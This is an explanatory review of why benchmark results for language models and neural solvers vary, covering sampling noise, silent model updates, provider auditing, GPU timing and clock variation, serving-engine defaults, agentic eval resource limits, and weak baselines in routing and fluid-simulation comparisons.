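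Coqueret, Llull and colleagues (2026), in *Randomness In Large Language Models*, traced how this variation affects regression results when models classify the sentiment of corporate filings. Besides sampling, rounding and silent updates, they name expert routing as a source of variation. Many large models send each token to only a few of their sub-networks, called experts, and a small numerical change can change which ones. Coqueret and colleagues conclude that researchers should treat a model's output as a draw from a distribution instead of a fixed measurement, and propose a reporting standard on that basis.

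The standard theory of measurement error shows what such noise does to a regression. Suppose the true sentiment scores have variance V and the model adds independent random errors with variance E. In a regression with sentiment as the only explanatory variable, the estimated slope shrinks on average to

V / (V + E)

of its true size. If E is a tenth of V, the slope comes out at 91 percent of its true value. Averaging four classifications of each filing divides E by four and brings the slope up to 98 percent. It doesn't help with mistakes the model makes every time.

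Noise also makes the result depend on which run the researcher used. In the abstract of a talk on finance research, Alex Kim warns that measures from a single run can produce unstable coefficients and spurious statistical significance.

### Silent updates and faults

A provider can change a model while keeping its name. *PromptResponse* (2026) cites the best-known example, in which Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 to tell prime numbers from composite ones. Its accuracy fell from 84 percent in March 2023 to 51 percent in June, about the same as random guessing. Many providers now offer dated versions, which fix the weights but not the software around them. Zhu and Zhang quote a warning from Anthropic that infrastructure changes can cause "minor differences in observable behavior" even with dated versions.

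Some differences are substantial. In August and early September 2025, three faults degraded Anthropic's Claude models, and the company published an unusually detailed account of them. Anthropic serves Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs, and the faults affected these platforms to different degrees.

One fault sent requests to servers set up for a different context length (the amount of text a model can take in). According to the status notice that Simon Willison (2025) quotes in *Anthropic status*, it affected a small share of Claude Sonnet 4 requests from 5 August and became more common from 29 August. Briefly's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude Performance Issues* reports that it reached 16 percent of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on 31 August. Another fault, a misconfiguration, corrupted some outputs.

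The remaining fault was in the compiler that translates programs for TPUs. It mistranslated a fast method for finding the most probable tokens, so the same weights could give worse text on a TPU than on a GPU. FAUN.dev's *Anthropic Unveils Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude's Performance Issues* reports that Anthropic fixed the compiler problem for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and for Opus 3 on 12 September. Anthropic also began the routing repair on 4 September, but completed it only on 16 September for customers of Google's cloud and on 18 September for those of Amazon Bedrock, so for two weeks a Claude score could depend on where the tester had bought access.

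Anthropic's evaluations missed the problem. In a later post, *Anthropic*, Willison quotes the company's explanation that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes and that privacy controls kept engineers from examining many of the affected conversations. Small effects on the score also make detection harder. If a fault reaches 16 percent of requests and spoils a fifth of the correct answers among them, the score falls by only about 3 percent, and in most hours the fault reached fewer requests than that. Anthropic also denied that it ever lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load, which outsiders can't verify because they can observe a drop in quality but not its cause.

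### One open model from many providers

When a model's weights are public, testers can compare providers with each other and with a copy they run themselves. Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, describes how the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis ran OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on the 2025 AIME competition 32 times per provider and found surprisingly different scores. If single runs are as noisy as in Hochlehnert and colleagues' tests of a smaller model, a gap of more than about 3 points between two given providers' averages is unlikely to be noise.

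Gao and colleagues compared whole distributions of text instead of scores. They collected several sampled answers to each prompt from the API and from the published weights, and counted the positions at which two answers have the same token. Their measure of distance is

(average matches within the reference answers) + (average matches within the API's answers) − 2 × (average matches between the two groups)

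If both groups come from the same model, the three averages are about equal and the distance is close to zero. In simulations with 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test typically detected a compressed or watermarked model 77 percent of the time. It was much worse at telling FP16 from FP32. This helps separate rounding from larger changes, because an endpoint that fails the test probably has a more serious problem than rounding.

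Eleven of the 31 Llama endpoints tested in the summer of 2024 failed. At the simulations' 5 percent false-alarm rate, one or two would be expected to fail by chance. Some endpoints' outputs were further from those of Meta's published weights than a different language model's would have been. The other 20 endpoints may not all have been faithful copies, because the test misses some compressed models.

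Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the open Kimi models, checks other providers against its own service with the *K2 Vendor Verifier*. It counts how often a model calls a software tool and checks whether each call has the required format. On 15 November 2025, Kimi K2 Thinking made 1,958 calls on Moonshot's standard service, 1,984 on its faster one and 1,703 on Fireworks, another host, all in the required format.

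The temperature was 1.0, so some variation was inevitable. But if requests are independent, the difference between two such counts should have a standard deviation of at most about 60. Fireworks' count was 255 below that of Moonshot's standard service, a gap more than four times that size. The counts don't show why, or whether the missing calls would have been useful. Moonshot competes with the hosts it tests, which is a reason to prefer its raw counts to its general statements about their quality.

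### Telling rounding noise from a real difference

Rounding noise mostly averages out over many runs, but the effect of a wrong setting or a bug usually doesn't. The kind of task on which results get worse is a clue to the cause. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, published with Kimi K2.6, describes checks built on this idea. The table combines some of these checks with evidence from other tests.

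| Possible cause | Observation that points to it |
|---|---|
| Rounding and changing batches | Repeated answers differ, but averages over many runs match the reference |
| Wrong sampling settings | The API accepts or ignores values it should reject |
| Wrong template or tool-call software | Tool calls are missing or malformed, while plain questions go well |
| Faulty image processing | Scores fall only on tasks with pictures |
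| Cache bugs or heavy quantization | Long answers get worse, while short ones look normal |
| Update or new fault | Averages shift on a particular date and stay there |

According to Kimi, many of the odd benchmark scores that users reported came from wrong sampling settings, so the company began to enforce the right ones on its own service. Templates, which turn a conversation into the exact text a model receives, can also cause errors even when the weights and settings are correct. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes a developer who tried to match Moonshot's tool-calling results on a private server and found that success depended on using a corrected template.

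Quantization is harder to identify from outside. Mild quantization changes the output only a little, and a provider might use quantization for only some requests. *Broken on Arrival* (2026) cites a study that found output-based checks unreliable in both situations. Accuracy scores can also fail to reveal quantization, as in Rane's FP8 runs.

A dishonest provider could also recognise an audit and answer it with the genuine model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes a method that is harder to spot because it sends each prompt to the API only once. The tester generates many answers to the same prompt from the published weights, scores them together with the API's answer, and records where the API's answer ranks. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely, so the ranks should be spread evenly over many prompts.

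All these comparisons need a trusted copy of the model. With a closed model such as GPT or Claude, an outsider can only compare the API's answers with its earlier ones. Gao and colleagues' test works for that too, but it can detect only that something changed between the two dates, so it would miss a fault present on both.

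## Timing studies: why the same model runs at different speeds

The largest measured differences in a model's speed come from settings in the serving software, but some of the variation comes from how people time the GPU and some from the chip itself.

### Timers and warm-up

A program on the CPU queues operations for the GPU. According to PyTorch, these operations are asynchronous by default, so the CPU can move on while the GPU is still working. A tester who reads the clock just before and after such a call measures how long it took to submit the work. A reply in *Cons of using torch.gpu.synchronize()*, a thread on PyTorch's forum, explains that the CPU must wait for the GPU both before the timer starts and before it stops. Stopping the timer too early makes the GPU look faster than it is, which would exaggerate a neural network's speed-up over a solver on a CPU.

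Waiting for the GPU introduces a smaller error. *What Irregularity Costs* (2026), which compares GPU programs written in CUDA C++, Rust and Triton, found that timing a single kernel launch also measures how long the CPU takes to detect that the GPU has finished. The operating system took about 130 microseconds to wake the waiting program, and this delay affected some programs more than others. One program seemed to have occasional runs four times slower than normal, although its kernel took the same time throughout. Timing several launches together and dividing the total by the number of launches greatly reduces the error.

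Programs can also hide work from the timer. Partly for this reason, *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a speed benchmark for GPU kernels, bans extra streams, which are separate queues of GPU work.

The first few runs are usually slower than the rest. According to the engineering blog of Speechmatics, a speech-recognition company, the library may be autotuning its convolutions, loading kernels that the program hasn't used before, or reserving memory that later runs will reuse. *KREX* (2026) measured how long each step takes in a typical command that tests a newly written kernel. Start-up and compilation took 81 percent of the command's 2.6 seconds, and the timed loop took only 0.22 seconds. Only that loop needs the GPU to itself. Another job on the same GPU can delay the check of the kernel's output but doesn't change its result.

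### Clock speed, power and heat

A GPU's clock speed changes while it works. The chip raises its clock speed until it reaches its maximum frequency or power limit, and lowers it if the chip draws too much power or gets too hot. During one session, *What Irregularity Costs* recorded a rise from 1,575 to 2,842 MHz, or 80 percent. A tester who ran all the trials of one program before those of another could easily mistake such a rise for a difference between the programs. The study avoided this mistake by alternating between programs.

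Jain, Morris and colleagues (2026) found in *PACER* that language models make the clock speed of AMD's MI300X especially unsteady. The chip adjusts its clock every one or two milliseconds, but many of a language model's kernels finish in less than a millisecond, and demanding kernels alternate with light ones. The chip may therefore raise its clock during a light kernel, just before a large matrix multiplication begins. Power then jumps above the 750-watt limit, in rare cases to 1.7 times the limit, and the chip slows down. As a result, the same kernel can run at a different speed each time.

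Most of these power peaks occur in prefill, so they mainly affect the time to first token. When Jain and colleagues capped the clock below its maximum, kernel times became steadier. Some models ran faster because the chip no longer slowed down so sharply after each peak. For Llama-3.1-405B on eight GPUs, the cap reduced the median time to first token by 9 to 12 percent. For DeepSeek V3.2, which uses many small kernels that need less power, the reduction was at most 1.2 percent.

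*PRISM* (Golden, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2025) measured this kind of variation in Meta's data centres. It repeated several matrix multiplications 1,000 times each on a typical GPU, and the times varied by 1 to 6.5 percent. According to the GPU's status codes, thermal limits caused 76 percent of the changes in clock speed.

### Differences between GPUs of the same type

Manufacturing isn't uniform, so one chip may need more power than another to run at the same clock speed. In *Not All GPUs Are Created Equal*, Sinha, Guliani and colleagues (2022) measured the resulting differences in speed on five large computing clusters, testing more than 90 percent of the GPUs in each. The largest cluster, Summit, has 27,648 NVIDIA V100s. Within each cluster, every tested GPU multiplied the same FP32 matrices 100 times. Run times within a cluster varied by 5 to 9 percent excluding outliers, but the slowest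 GPUs took about 1.5 times as long as the median.

The researchers traced the clocks of two V100s at the extremes of one cluster. Both had a 300-watt power limit and ran at about 44 °C. One reached the power limit at a lower frequency and ran at a median of 1,327 MHz, while the other ran at 1,440 MHz. That is 8.5 percent faster, and the multiplication times differed by 8 percent. Better cooling wouldn't have removed this difference. In the water-cooled clusters, temperatures varied less than in the air-cooled ones, but speeds varied about as much.

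On one air-cooled cluster, Sinha and colleagues also compared different kinds of work.

| Work | Variation between GPUs |
|---|---|
| Training ResNet-50 on four GPUs at once | 22% |
| Training ResNet-50 on one GPU | 14% |
| FP32 matrix multiplication | 9% |
| Training BERT, a language model, on four GPUs at once | 8% |
| PageRank, which ranks the nodes of a network | 1% |
| LAMMPS, a molecular simulation | under 1% |

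PageRank and LAMMPS spend most of their time waiting for memory, so they seldom reach the power limit and the clock stays at its maximum. Clock speed doesn't explain all the variation, though. Most GPUs also ran at maximum clock speed while training ResNet-50, yet its run time varied the most. One reason is that four GPUs working together have to wait for the slowest.

Sinha and colleagues used GPUs that are now several generations old, and their neural-network tests measured training. Wawdhane, Kumar and Das (2026), in *GEM*, tested inference with a 7-billion-weight DeepSeek model on 128 NVIDIA L40 GPUs. The fastest GPU produced 27.7 percent more tokens per second than the slowest. This figure compares the two extremes, while Sinha and colleagues' percentages leave out the outliers, so the difference doesn't mean that variation has tripled since 2022. Golden and colleagues, who tested more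 than 20,000 GPUs from the V100 to the H200, found variation of 1.6 to 14 percent between GPUs running the same matrix multiplication.

These differences persist over time. Among eight L40s in one machine, Wawdhane and colleagues found a gap of up to 7.7 percent over a week, and the same GPUs were fastest and slowest at every batch size tested. The gap grew with the batch size, which fits Sinha and colleagues' results, since larger batches require more arithmetic per memory read and so push the chip closer to its limits. Repeating a test on one GPU therefore gives a more precise estimate of that GPU's speed, but not of the speed of other GPUs of the same type. On the air-cooled cluster, 18 percent of the GPUs were 6 to 7 percent slower than the fastest. A researcher who ran two models on different GPUs there could have mistaken a difference between the chips for a difference between the models.

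Timings can be very steady when the machine stays the same. In *Benchmarking LLM Inference on Desktop-Scale NVIDIA Grace Blackwell Clusters*, Bhimani, Escobar and colleagues (2026) ran 17 models on two small desktop machines reserved for the experiment. They warmed up the server for at least two minutes, then measured for at least ten. Across three fresh server starts, the standard deviation of throughput was typically 0.4 percent of the average.

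### A 64-fold gap between two serving engines

Software settings can change waiting times far more than differences between chips do. *A Controlled Experimental Evaluation of Configuration and Cache Architecture* (Anwar and Keshvadi, 2026) compared vLLM with SGLang, another open-source serving engine. Both engines ran Llama-3.1-8B on NVIDIA's 24 GB L4 GPU and received the same stream of requests.

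The requests imitated groups of AI agents, in which a planner sends the first request, four workers follow, and a final agent combines their results. In the main tests, prompts were 4,096 tokens long and shared their first 90 percent. The researchers ran each test three times per engine, with different random arrival times. In all, they measured 63,288 requests in 99 runs.

With default settings and 8,192-token prompts, vLLM's median time to first token was 64 times as long as SGLang's. With 4,096-token prompts and 1.68 requests arriving per second, it was 36 times as long. SGLang could sustain 1.94 requests per second and vLLM 1.40. Caching may explain the difference, because SGLang can reuse a shared prompt opening of any length, while vLLM reuses text only in blocks of 16 tokens.

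The default settings also differed in chunked prefill. An engine that processes a long prompt in one step instead of in chunks delays answers already in progress. The tested version of vLLM turned on chunked prefill only if the maximum context was longer than 32,768 tokens, while SGLang turned it on for any GPU with less than 25 GB of memory. On a 24 GB GPU with a maximum context of 16,384 tokens, SGLang therefore used chunked prefill and vLLM didn't.

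Anwar and Keshvadi then turned it on in vLLM, with the same chunk size as SGLang, and repeated three of the tests. In the table, the gap in waiting time is vLLM's time to first token divided by SGLang's, and the gap in throughput is SGLang's throughput divided by vLLM's. The 95th percentile is the time within which 95 percent of requests receive their first token.

| Test | Measure | Gap with default settings | Gap with matched settings | Share of gap removed |
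|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.72 requests per second | Median wait | 1.09 | 0.95 | – |
| 0.72 requests per second | 95th percentile | 8.10 | 2.44 | 57% |
| 1.68 requests per second | Median wait | 36.4 | 12.3 | 30% |
| 1.68 requests per second | 95th percentile | 4.16 | 1.70 | 63% |
| 1.68 requests per second | Throughput | 1.22 | 1.046 | 78% |
| 8,192-token prompts | Median wait | 64.1 | 3.94 | 67% |
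| 8,192-token prompts | 95th percentile | 27.0 | 6.43 | 43% |

The one setting reduced SGLang's lead in throughput from 22 percent to 4.6 percent. The last column uses a logarithmic scale, as is usual for ratios. If R is the default gap and M the matched gap, the share removed is

ln(R / M) / ln(R)

This explains why a fall from 36.4 to 12.3 counts as only 30 percent.

SGLang's settings were the same in both rounds, so it serves as a useful control. Its waiting times were 0.5 to 11.7 percent shorter in the second round, which ran on a newly built cluster. vLLM's median time to first token fell to less than a third of its earlier value at 1.68 requests per second, and to about a seventeenth with 8,192-token prompts. The new cluster can't explain changes that large. Chunked prefill also slowed later tokens, raising vLLM's time for each one from 112 to 125 milliseconds at 1.68 requests per second.

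Another test is evidence against the cache as the main explanation. If SGLang's cache were responsible, its advantage should grow as prompts share more text, but the advantage reversed. vLLM's median wait was 1.53 times SGLang's with 30 percent of the text shared, and 0.81 times SGLang's with 90 percent shared. This test used only the default settings, and chunked prefill could explain the result, because an engine has less of each prompt left to process when more of it is cached.

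The exact ratios are uncertain because each is based on three runs. With matched settings and 8,192-token prompts, vLLM's median waits were 1.3, 3.2 and 9.8 seconds, so the remaining gap of 3.94 could be due to chance. SGLang's advantage at the 95th percentile is clearer, and it remained in two tests where both engines completed almost the same number of requests. Anwar and Keshvadi suspect the order of service is the cause. SGLang first serves the waiting requests with the most cached text, while vLLM serves them in order of arrival. They didn't test this separately, and the engines also use different attention kernels and memory settings.

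Newer versions of vLLM turn on chunked prefill by default, so these ratios don't describe them. But vLLM's defaults can still depend on the hardware it detects. Bhimani and colleagues found that a recent version processed at most 2,048 tokens per step on their desktop machines, which have 128 GB of memory. vLLM uses a higher limit only if the GPU reports at least 70 GiB of memory, and these machines don't report a total.

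### How a small shortfall becomes a long wait

With matched settings and 1.68 requests per second, the engines' throughputs differed by only 4.6 percent, but vLLM's median wait was still 12.3 times as long as SGLang's. Requests arrived slightly faster than vLLM could process them, so its queue grew throughout the test, while SGLang kept up.

Suppose 1,000 requests arrive at a steady rate over ten minutes and a server completes 956 of them, which is 4.4 percent too few. At the end, 44 requests are still waiting. At 956 requests per ten minutes, the server needs another 28 seconds to clear them, so the last request waits about 28 seconds. A request that arrived halfway through the test waits about 14. In general, if the server falls short by a fraction δ and the test lasts for a time T, the request that arrives halfway through waits about

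δ / (1 − δ) × T / 2

The wait is proportional to T, so the result depends on how long the test runs. If another server keeps up with the requests and has a median wait of one second, the slower server's median wait would be about 8 times as long in a five-minute test, 15 times in a ten-minute test and 29 times in a twenty-minute test.

Anwar and Keshvadi checked this formula against the seven runs in which vLLM fell behind and SGLang kept up. Its predictions followed the measured waits fairly well but were on average 1.6 times as long. In their workload, agents send later requests only after receiving earlier answers, so a slow server also receives requests more slowly. The formula therefore explains why the gap is so large but doesn't predict its exact size.

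Small differences in capacity also matter just below saturation, because requests tend to arrive in bursts. In the simplest textbook model, a server handles one request at a time, and both the gaps between arrivals and the service times are random. The average time from arrival to completion is then

1 / (capacity − arrival rate)

If 1.5 requests arrive per second, a server that can handle 1.6 per second takes 10 seconds per request on average, including waiting, and one that can handle 1.7 takes 5, so about 6% more capacity halves the time. Serving engines process many requests at once, so their numbers will differ, but their waits rise steeply near capacity for the same reason.

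Bursts also make timings near saturation hard to repeat. At 1.2 requests per second, vLLM's median waits with default settings were 3.0, 3.3 and 10.1 seconds in three runs that differed only in their random seed. At 0.72 requests per second and below, medians from repeated runs typically agreed within about 8 percent for vLLM and 1 percent for SGLang. The time per token after the first was steady at every load, which suggests that the variation came from the queue and not from the GPU.

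### Longer answers take more time

A change in the length of a model's output can affect its timing much more than a slow chip does. In the reasoning models Yuan and colleagues tested, answer length had a standard deviation of more than 9,000 tokens across platforms. At 50 tokens per second, 9,000 extra tokens add three minutes, while a chip that takes 8 percent longer adds only 16 seconds to a 10,000-token answer.

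A comparison of time per answer can end up measuring answer length instead of speed. Bhimani and colleagues avoided this by making every model write a fixed number of tokens, even if it would have stopped earlier. This works well for comparing hardware, but it doesn't show how long a user would wait for a complete answer. Tokens per second is less sensitive to length, although longer answers take up more of the key-value cache and leave less room for other requests.

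Timing can also change the output, because a delay to one answer can put later requests into different batches.

### Time limits and scores

Speed affects a benchmark score directly if the test has a time limit. In ten minutes, a model can write 30,000 tokens at 50 tokens per second, but only about 27,800 on a chip that takes 8 percent longer per token. A correct answer of 29,000 tokens would pass on the first chip but run out of time on the second.

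Coding agents install software and run programs, so their performance depends on more than the model's speed. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) tests how the computer an agent works on affects its score. The experiment used Terminal-Bench 2.0, which gives agents command-line tasks and recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each.

Anthropic ran the same Claude model on the same tasks under six resource settings. These ranged from no limit to a strict cap, under which the system stopped a task as soon as it exceeded the recommended resources.

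| Resource limit | Tasks that failed because of infrastructure errors | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| The recommended amount | 5.8% | – |
| Three times that amount | 2.1% | Within the noise |
| No limit | 0.5% | +6 points |

Tripling the resources prevented many crashes but hardly changed the score, because most of the agents that crashed wouldn't have solved the task anyway. Above triple, the score rose faster than the errors fell, because the extra memory allowed solutions that hadn't been possible before. In one task, fitting a statistical model, some AI models start by installing a standard set of data-science packages, and under tight limits they run out of memory before writing any code. Other models write the mathematics themselves and need much less memory. A tight limit therefore favours some models and could change their ranking.

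The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where agents fix bugs in existing software. Anthropic gave agents up to five times the usual memory on 227 problems, with ten attempts at each, and the score rose 1.54 points. The company recommends scepticism about leads under 3 points unless the testers have documented and matched their configurations.

Differences between runs can be just as large. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts at problems from SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench. A score could differ by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. Averaging over several runs reduces this noise but doesn't remove the effect of a memory limit, which applies to every run.

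Anthropic's experiment varied memory and processing power, not the speed of the model, so it doesn't measure how much a slow GPU lowers a score. The company says time limits also matter in some configurations. It has noticed pass rates changing with the time of day, probably because its API is slower when traffic is heavy, but it hasn't measured this effect.

Terminal-Bench (2026) has since revised 28 tasks for version 2.1, and pass rates rose most where earlier failures had come from outdated software, unsuitable resource limits or unclear instructions. For version 4.0, Terminal-Bench used Anthropic's method to set resources and gave every task an eight-hour time limit. The strongest models now rarely run out of time, but Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes does. It used 21.6 billion tokens in its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5.

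## Audits of published comparisons with conventional solvers

A neural network and a conventional solver usually run on different machines, so which is faster depends on the machines used. A published speed-up also depends on which solver the researchers compared against and how long they let it run. Most audits of these comparisons cover delivery route planning or fluid simulation.

### No common clock

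In the capacitated vehicle routing problem, vans of limited capacity start from a depot, visit every customer once and return, and the aim is to minimise the total distance. Finding the best routes takes too long when there are many customers, so conventional solvers use heuristics, which search for good routes without proving that none are better. One of the strongest is hybrid genetic search (HGS), which combines parts of existing solutions and then improves the result with small changes. Many neural methods build the routes one stop at a time, using a network to score the possible next stops.

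*Simulation-guided Beam Search for Neural Combinatorial Optimization* (Choo, Kwon and colleagues, 2022) tested the neural method SGBS on 10,000 problems with 100 customers each. It also combined SGBS with EAS, which keeps adjusting part of the network to each problem during the search. LKH3 is a conventional heuristic.

| Method | Processor | Time for all 10,000 problems | Extra distance compared with HGS |
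|---|---|---|---|
| HGS | One CPU | 54 hours | – |
| LKH3 | One CPU | 6 days | 0.53% |
| SGBS | One A100 GPU | 10 minutes | 0.62% |
| SGBS with EAS | One A100 GPU | 6 hours | 0.20% |
| SGBS with EAS, longer run | One A100 GPU | 30 hours | 0.11% |

Choo and colleagues write that the CPU times are "not meant for direct comparison" with the GPU times, although comparing them directly makes SGBS appear 324 times as fast as HGS. They describe their best method as competitive with conventional methods in quality but not in runtime.

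The comparison is uneven because an A100 costs far more than a CPU core. The problems are independent, so a 64-core server could solve 64 at a time with HGS and finish in about 51 minutes. SGBS would then be about five times faster, rather than 324 times.

The GPU also solves the problems in batches. Ten minutes for 10,000 problems is a throughput of one every 0.06 seconds, but a dispatcher with a single problem would wait longer than that. In *Routing Arena*, Thyssens, Falkner and colleagues (2023) object that total runtime mainly measures how well a method runs in parallel, and note that researchers hadn't considered spreading conventional solvers over many cores.

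The time for a heuristic also depends on when the researchers stop it. HGS took about 19 seconds per problem in the table, but it finds most of its improvements much earlier. Thyssens and colleagues gave it 120 seconds on each of 128 similar problems. Its final routes were on average 0.0058 percent longer than the best known, and its average gap over the whole 120 seconds was only 0.0124 percent. The time it spent with a gap of more than 0.62 percent, the figure for SGBS in the table, can therefore have been at most about

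(0.0124 − 0.0058) × 120 / (0.62 − 0.0058) ≈ 1.3 seconds

HGS probably needs little more than a second to match SGBS, which would reduce SGBS's speed advantage from 324-fold to about 20-fold even with HGS on one CPU core. The estimate is rough because the two papers used different machines, but HGS would be faster on 64 cores.

Finally, the times do not include training time. Choo and colleagues report that two hours of training are enough for SGBS with EAS to reach about the same solution quality as LKH3. Other methods can need several weeks of training, and a user whose problems change may have to train again.

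### Seven of ten fluid results reversed

The most thorough audit covers fluid simulation. Engineers describe flows with partial differential equations, which relate the rates at which quantities such as velocity change in space and time. Standard solvers divide space into a grid and advance the solution in small time steps. A neural network trained on their output can produce an approximate solution much faster.

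McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, tried to find every paper that used machine learning to solve a fluid-related equation and compared the method's speed with that of a standard solver. They searched the publications of 258 researchers and the papers that cite two key works, and kept 82 of 358 candidates. The search ended on 1 April 2023. They excluded physics-informed neural networks, a popular family of methods already known to be slower than standard solvers on this kind of problem.

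Of the 82 papers, 76 claimed to beat the standard solver. McGreivy and Hakim checked whether each of the 76 had compared the methods at equal accuracy or equal runtime, and whether it had used an efficient solver. Sixty of them, or 79 percent, failed at least one of these checks. Another two were doubtful and 14 were fair. The papers with fair comparisons tended to report smaller gains.

Equal accuracy matters because a solver can also trade accuracy for speed. A two-dimensional grid with n cells in each direction has n² cells to update. For many flows the time step must also shrink in proportion to the cell size, so the number of steps grows with n and the total work grows roughly as n³. Making the grid ten times coarser in each direction therefore cuts the work by a factor of about a thousand, which could make the same solver about a thousand times faster. If researchers compare an approximate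 network with a solver on a very fine grid, the measured speedup may reflect the extra work the solver does for accuracy that the network doesn't provide.

McGreivy and Hakim then reran ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines. These are six of them:

| Neural method | Equation | Published result | Result with a stronger baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier neural operator | Two-dimensional flow | Up to 1,000 times faster | 7 times faster |
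| DeepONet | One-dimensional transport | 24 times faster | 10 times slower |
| Physics-informed DeepONet | One-dimensional Burgers' equation | Up to 1,000 times faster | 10 times slower |
| Solver by Kochkov and colleagues | Two-dimensional flow | Up to 80 times faster | Slightly slower |
| Method by de Lara and Ferrer | One-dimensional Burgers' equation | 22 to 75 times faster | 4 to 10 times slower |
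| Method by Tang and colleagues | Two-dimensional Poisson equation | 12 times faster | 35 to 500 times slower |

Against stronger baselines, the standard solver won in seven of the ten cases. The Fourier neural operator was one of the three exceptions. The original paper reported 0.005 seconds for the network and 2.2 seconds for a solver on a grid of 256 by 256 cells. The stronger baseline was a more sophisticated solver that used only 7 by 7 cells and represented the solution in each cell as a curved surface instead of a single value. The network was still seven times faster, but it ran on a GPU while the solver ran on a laptop's CPU.

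The reruns don't show that seven in ten of all such results would reverse, because McGreivy and Hakim mostly chose highly cited papers on one- and two-dimensional problems with simple shapes, for which very efficient solvers exist. Whether a baseline is efficient is also partly a matter of judgement. They invited the papers' authors to point out mistakes and received 15 replies, seven agreeing and six disagreeing. They corrected seven table entries as a result. But they passed any baseline they were unsure about, so 79 percent may be too low.

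Selective reporting makes the literature look even better. Of the 76 papers that claimed an advantage, 80 percent mentioned speed or the amount of computation used, relative to a standard solver, in their abstracts. Only 8 percent did so among 60 papers on physics-informed networks, where the comparison would have been unfavourable. McGreivy's doctoral thesis, *Differentiable Programming for Computational Plasma Physics* (2024), which includes the audit, concludes that machine learning for these equations is less promising than it first seemed.

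### Weak baselines distort more than noise does

Random variation in timing can't explain errors of this size. Suppose a network's time came out 30 percent too low and the solver's 30 percent too high, which is more than most of the variation between GPUs of the same type. The speed-up would be too large by a factor of

1.3 / 0.7 ≈ 1.9

In nine of McGreivy and Hakim's ten reruns, the stronger baseline was at least 100 times as fast as the original. Noise makes some speed-ups too large and others too small, so it partly averages out over many papers, while a weak baseline always makes the network's speed-up too large.

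Most of the distortion in this field comes from the choice of solver and the accuracy demanded of it. The difference between CPUs and GPUs is again not the main cause. McGreivy and Hakim considered most of the papers' hardware choices reasonable. The solver by Kochkov and colleagues lost its lead even when everything ran on a GPU, because the stronger baseline was more than 80 times as fast as the weaker one on that hardware. Repeating the timings would make the measured ratio more precise but would not remove the distortion.

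Routing research has similar problems. *Guidelines for the Computational Testing of Machine Learning approaches to Vehicle Routing* (Accorsi, Lodi and Vigo, 2021) says that most machine-learning papers wrongly count Google's OR-Tools among the best open-source routing solvers. In a test it cites, which gave every solver the same time on the same machine, OR-Tools produced routes 4.01 percent longer than the best known, compared with 0.11 percent for HGS. A network could easily beat OR-Tools and still be far behind HGS. Wouter Kool, who initiated the *EURO Meets NeurIPS 2022 Vehicle Routing Competition* to bring machine learning and operations research together, says on ORTEC's web page for the competition that machine-learning researchers use advanced models but often fail to outperform conventional methods.

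Kim, Park and Kim (2021), in *Learning Collaborative Policies to Solve NP-hard Routing Problems*, say that their main objective is not to outperform specialised solvers such as Concorde, which solves only the travelling salesman problem. They want methods that they can adapt to problems that have no good solver. A comparison with Concorde reveals little about how well a method adapts, but a paper that claims its method is faster still needs one.

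### Converting times to a common machine

The simplest remedy is to run everything on the same hardware. Accorsi and colleagues recommend a single CPU thread, which is standard practice in routing research. If running the network that way would take too long, they ask researchers to report how much the GPU speeds up the network and what share of the total time the network takes. A reader can then estimate the CPU time. If a run takes a time T, of which a fraction f goes to the network, and the GPU speeds up the network by a factor g, the estimate is

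T × (1 − f + f × g)

A ten-second run that spends 80 percent of its time in a network sped up 30-fold would take about 242 seconds on the CPU.

This is a good way to compare algorithms, but it doesn't show which system a company should buy. A network's ability to use a GPU is an advantage if the company has one. Accorsi and colleagues accept that algorithms in everyday use should exploit the best available hardware, and they note that a GPU can also speed up some conventional methods, in one case by up to 40 times.

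They also recommend including the best available solvers and averaging randomised methods over several runs, typically 10 or 50. Researchers should use a statistical test, such as the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, to check whether differences between two methods on the same problems could be due to chance. For an exact solver, they should report when it found its best solution, because it may spend most of its time proving that no better one exists. Accorsi and Vigo developed FILO, one of the recommended solvers, but the tests by Thyssens and colleagues, in which it ranked second on average behind HGS, support the choice.

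When researchers can't rerun an older method, they can scale its published running time by the relative speeds of the processors. Many use scores from PassMark, a company that publishes benchmark results for computer parts. Accorsi and colleagues give the example of two Intel processors with single-thread scores of 2,277 and 594. Dividing a time measured on the slower processor by 3.83, the ratio of their scores, gives an estimate for the faster one. They call this estimate rough because a program's speed also depends on other components, such as memory.

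Thyssens and colleagues built such scaling into Routing Arena, a set of tests for neural and conventional routing methods. For programs that use one CPU thread, the reference machine has a score of 2,000, and the converted time is

measured time × machine's score / 2,000

If a machine with a score of 3,000 takes 4 seconds, the result counts as 6 seconds. Routing Arena also shortens the time limit on faster machines, so each method can do about the same amount of work.

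GPUs are harder to convert. Routing Arena's formula for a machine with one CPU and one GPU is

score = ½ × (CPU score + ½ × (3D graphics score + 2D graphics score))

and the reference value is 9,960. The published example doesn't match this formula. It combines a CPU score of 2,714 with graphics scores of 17,177 and 979, and shortens a limit of 240 seconds to 207. The formula gives a score of 5,896, which would lengthen the limit to about 405 seconds. Without the outer ½, the result is about 203 seconds, so the printed formula probably contains one ½ too many. Anyone who applied it as printed could give a neural method twice the intended time.

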